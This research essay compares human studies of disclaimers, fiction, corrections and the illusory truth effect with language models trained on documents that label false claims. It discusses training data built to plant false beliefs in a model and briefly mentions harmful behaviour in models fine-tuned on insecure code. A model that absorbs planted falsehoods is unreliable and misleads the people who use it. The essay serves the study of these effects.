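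Nadarevic and Bell estimated that people who saw mostly true claims recognised 64% of the false ones and remembered the label for 66% of those. This means they recognised about 22% of the false claims without remembering that they were false. In the other group, the figure was about 20%. Participants took the test after only a short questionnaire, and a longer delay might well have increased the share.

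Believing a claim can also affect where people remember it coming from. Fragale and Heath (2004), cited by Pantazi and colleagues, showed that people tend to attribute information they believe to truthful sources. Someone who finds a rumour convincing may come to remember reading it somewhere respectable, which then seems like a reason to believe it.

Clearer labels don't necessarily help readers keep true and false information apart. *Processing of veracity cues* reports two studies of coherent event descriptions in which the labels for true and false information were either easy or hard to tell apart. People recalled true information better and mistook false information for true more often than the reverse, and clearer labels made little difference to this bias. More conspicuous disclaimers didn't help language models much either.

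### What people learn from novels and stories

Fiction is a harder case than a statement in red type, because a story mixes invented events with accurate information. A reader of a detective novel set in Paris can reasonably learn that the Seine runs through the city without concluding that the murder took place. The reader has to decide which parts to take as fact, usually without help from the author.

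People get a lot of practice at separating fiction from fact, starting in early childhood. According to *Memory of Fictional Information*, a theoretical framework for research on how people remember fiction, children begin pretend play at around 12 months. The framework describes remembering fiction separately from fact as a basic human capacity. People can use remembered facts to make plans and update their beliefs, and their actions are generally more successful when based on fact. Stories can still let readers explore real social issues safely.

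Yet readers do absorb some false details from stories. Marsh, Meade and Roediger (2003) had people read stories that contained wrong facts about the world and then take a general-knowledge test. Reading a wrong fact made people more likely to give it as an answer. They also often thought they had known it before the experiment, which is a failure of source monitoring (keeping track of where a memory came from). Pantazi and colleagues describe a later study by Marsh and Fazio (2006) in which people picked up misinformation even from stories that were fairly easy to read, so this can happen without overloading the reader.

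What readers already know affects how much a story changes their minds. Prentice, Gerrig and Bailis (1997) gave students stories that contained poorly supported claims and were set at either their own university or another one. The claims influenced students who read about the other university but not those who read about their own. Familiarity with the setting may have given them a reason to examine what the characters said.

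Becoming absorbed in a story seems to have the opposite effect. Green and Brock (2000) found that people who felt more absorbed in a story held beliefs closer to those it implied, and that it made little difference whether the researchers presented the story as fact or fiction. Readers who become absorbed may already be more willing to accept a story's views, so the correlation alone can't show that absorption changed their beliefs. But the weak effect of the fiction label is informative because the researchers controlled which label readers saw.

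Appel and Richter (2007) measured people's beliefs soon after they had read a fictional story and again two weeks later, and found that the story had a larger effect after the delay. Source monitoring may explain this. At first, readers remember that a claim came from a story and discount it. If they forget the story sooner than the claim, they lose their reason for discounting it and the claim becomes more persuasive.

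These experiments mostly concern incidental facts and general attitudes. They don't show that reading a murderer's speech makes people more inclined to murder, and they aren't evidence about whether people develop the kind of harmful behaviour that appears in models fine-tuned on insecure code.

### Do corrections work?

Correcting a false claim reduces its influence but often doesn't eliminate it. Johnson and Seifert (1994) demonstrated this with a series of messages about a warehouse fire. Participants read early on that a cupboard had contained paint and gas cylinders, and later that it had been empty. People who remembered the correction still relied on the paint and gas when they answered questions about the fire, for example to explain the thick smoke. Psychologists call this the continued influence effect.

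The correction left the fire unexplained. When the researchers supplied another cause, such as evidence of arson, people relied less on the retracted one. This fits Hasson and colleagues' argument that people handle a denial better when it gives them something else to remember. Raza and colleagues' success in training language models on corrections is a loose parallel.

A correction has to repeat the claim it corrects, and people tend to rate a statement as truer when they have met it before. Psychologists call this the illusory truth effect. A common explanation is that familiar statements are easier to process and that people take this ease as a sign of truth. Fazio and colleagues (2015) found the effect even for statements that contradicted what people already knew. If a myth still felt familiar after readers had forgotten the correction, a page that debunked it could make them more likely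 to believe it.

In an early study, Skurnik and colleagues (2005) found that repeatedly telling older adults that a claim was false made them more likely to remember it as true three days later. This resembles what happens when a language model trains on many documents that all carry a warning that a claim is false.

More recent work is more reassuring. *Can corrections spread misinformation to new audiences?* (2020) tested a case where this kind of backfire should be more likely, in which people first meet a claim in the text that corrects it. Its third experiment had about 400 participants in three groups. One group saw only fact-checks, another saw them while doing a distracting task, and the third saw nothing about the claims. After a delay, undistracted readers believed the false claims less than people who had seen nothing about them, and relied on the claims less in their reasoning.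 The fact-checks neither helped nor harmed distracted readers.

Fact-checks that confirmed a true claim raised belief in it whether or not readers were distracted. The average belief rating for true claims was 4.03 among people who had seen nothing, 5.49 among undistracted readers and 5.11 among distracted ones. So distraction cancelled the effect of a denial but left the effect of a confirmation mostly intact. A Spinozan would expect this difference, although true and false claims may have differed in other ways. But even distracted readers did not end up believing what the fact-check had denied, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that people accept everything they fail to reject.

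### How people and models compare

A person who reads a labelled claim and a model that trains on one both process the label. Undistracted people can often use it to limit how much the claim influences them, as the one-year difference in prison terms suggests. Models usually can't do this with a disclaimer they trained on, although they understand the same disclaimer when it is in their prompt.

Describing training as Spinozan, with the model accepting each sentence and never reaching the second step of rejecting it, is misleading in one respect. Gilbert and colleagues thought that people fail to reject claims because they lack attention at that moment, and that more attention fixes the problem. A model training on a disclaimer doesn't run short of attention in this sense, because its training has no second step that an interruption could prevent.

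People learn as they read, whereas a model can read a text in its prompt without any change to its weights. A memory test a few minutes after reading can therefore be compared either to a model with the document still in its prompt or to a model after training. The first comparison is better for studying whether people can use a label they have recently seen, and the second for studying what they retain once the text is gone. Human studies with a delay of several days or weeks are closer to training than the original experiments on interruption are.

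Forgetting also works differently in people and models. People's memory for a claim and their memory for its source can fade at different speeds, which may be why Appel and Richter found that the influence of fiction grew over two weeks. A model's weights don't change while it is in use, so its beliefs don't drift over time. The label's influence is already weak immediately after training. Further training is the closest equivalent to the passage of time, and it may also weaken the label's influence, as in the unstable solution that Mayne and colleagues found. But that model kept training on the claim, whereas people forget labels even without seeing the claim again.

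Prior knowledge seems to affect people and language models more similarly, making both less susceptible to claims they already have reason to doubt. The students in Prentice and colleagues' experiment resisted claims about a place they knew, and disclaimers helped language models mainly with claims that were already hard to believe. But the illusory truth effect and Llama's false belief about cake temperatures suggest that prior knowledge offers only partial protection.

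The measured effects seem much larger in models than in people. After training on a claim labelled false, models usually assert it outright, while the students in the crime experiments mostly shifted their judgments by between half and one and a third times the typical spread of scores. This difference doesn't show that people are much better at separating a claim from its label, because the results measure different things after very different amounts of exposure.

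### Why the belief scores can't be compared directly

Participants in Pantazi and colleagues' first experiment heard each of the seven false statements in a report once. Slocum and colleagues trained their model on 40,000 documents about a single claim. Nobody knows what a person would believe after reading 40,000 articles about baking cakes at 450 °F, each with a disclaimer at the top. A person would probably wonder why anyone had written the articles and check whether the claim was true.

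Human and model studies also use different measures. Human studies record remembered labels, recommended prison terms, ratings and reaction times, while model studies usually report the share of answers that fit the false claim. A student who recommends an extra year in prison may not believe that the robber had a gun, and a model that repeats a claim when asked may not use it elsewhere. A person who has forgotten a claim can also say "I don't know", which would not count as resisting it by Penman's measure.

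Standardised effect sizes don't solve this. Cohen's $d$ depends on how much individuals differ, as well as on how far the average moves. If an experiment changes the average prison term by one year and individual answers have a standard deviation of two years, $d$ is 0.5. If the standard deviation is 0.2 years, the same change gives a $d$ of 5. People's answers vary because people differ in knowledge, attention and temperament, while repeated answers from one trained model vary for other reasons, such as random sampling and the wording of the question.

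A more useful comparison would measure how much of a claim's influence the label prevents. With $B$ for the average belief score, this is

$$\text{protection} = 1 - \frac{B_{\text{labelled}} - B_{\text{none}}}{B_{\text{unlabelled}} - B_{\text{none}}}$$

The three scores come from groups that read the claim with a label, read it without one, or never read it. If unlabelled documents raise belief from 10 to 60 and labelled ones raise it from 10 to 20, the label has prevented 80% of the effect. If the two kinds of document have the same effect, protection is zero, whatever scale the researchers used. Penman's results on Ed Sheeran suggest that protection was about zero, because labels made no difference to how often the model resisted the claim.

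The human experiments described here don't provide the same figure. In the crime studies, every participant read labelled falsehoods, so no group read them unlabelled or read only the true statements. The third fact-checking experiment included people who had seen nothing about the claims, but nobody who had seen the false claims without a correction.

Penman's shorter tests would be a practical starting point because each used only six short passages, few enough for a person to read. One group of volunteers could read the same passages about a made-up novelist, with the same warnings before and after, while other groups read them without warnings or not at all. They could answer Penman's questions that day and again two weeks later, with "I don't know" as an option for both the volunteers and the model. Some volunteers would need to read the passages more than once, because the model would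 have done so too.
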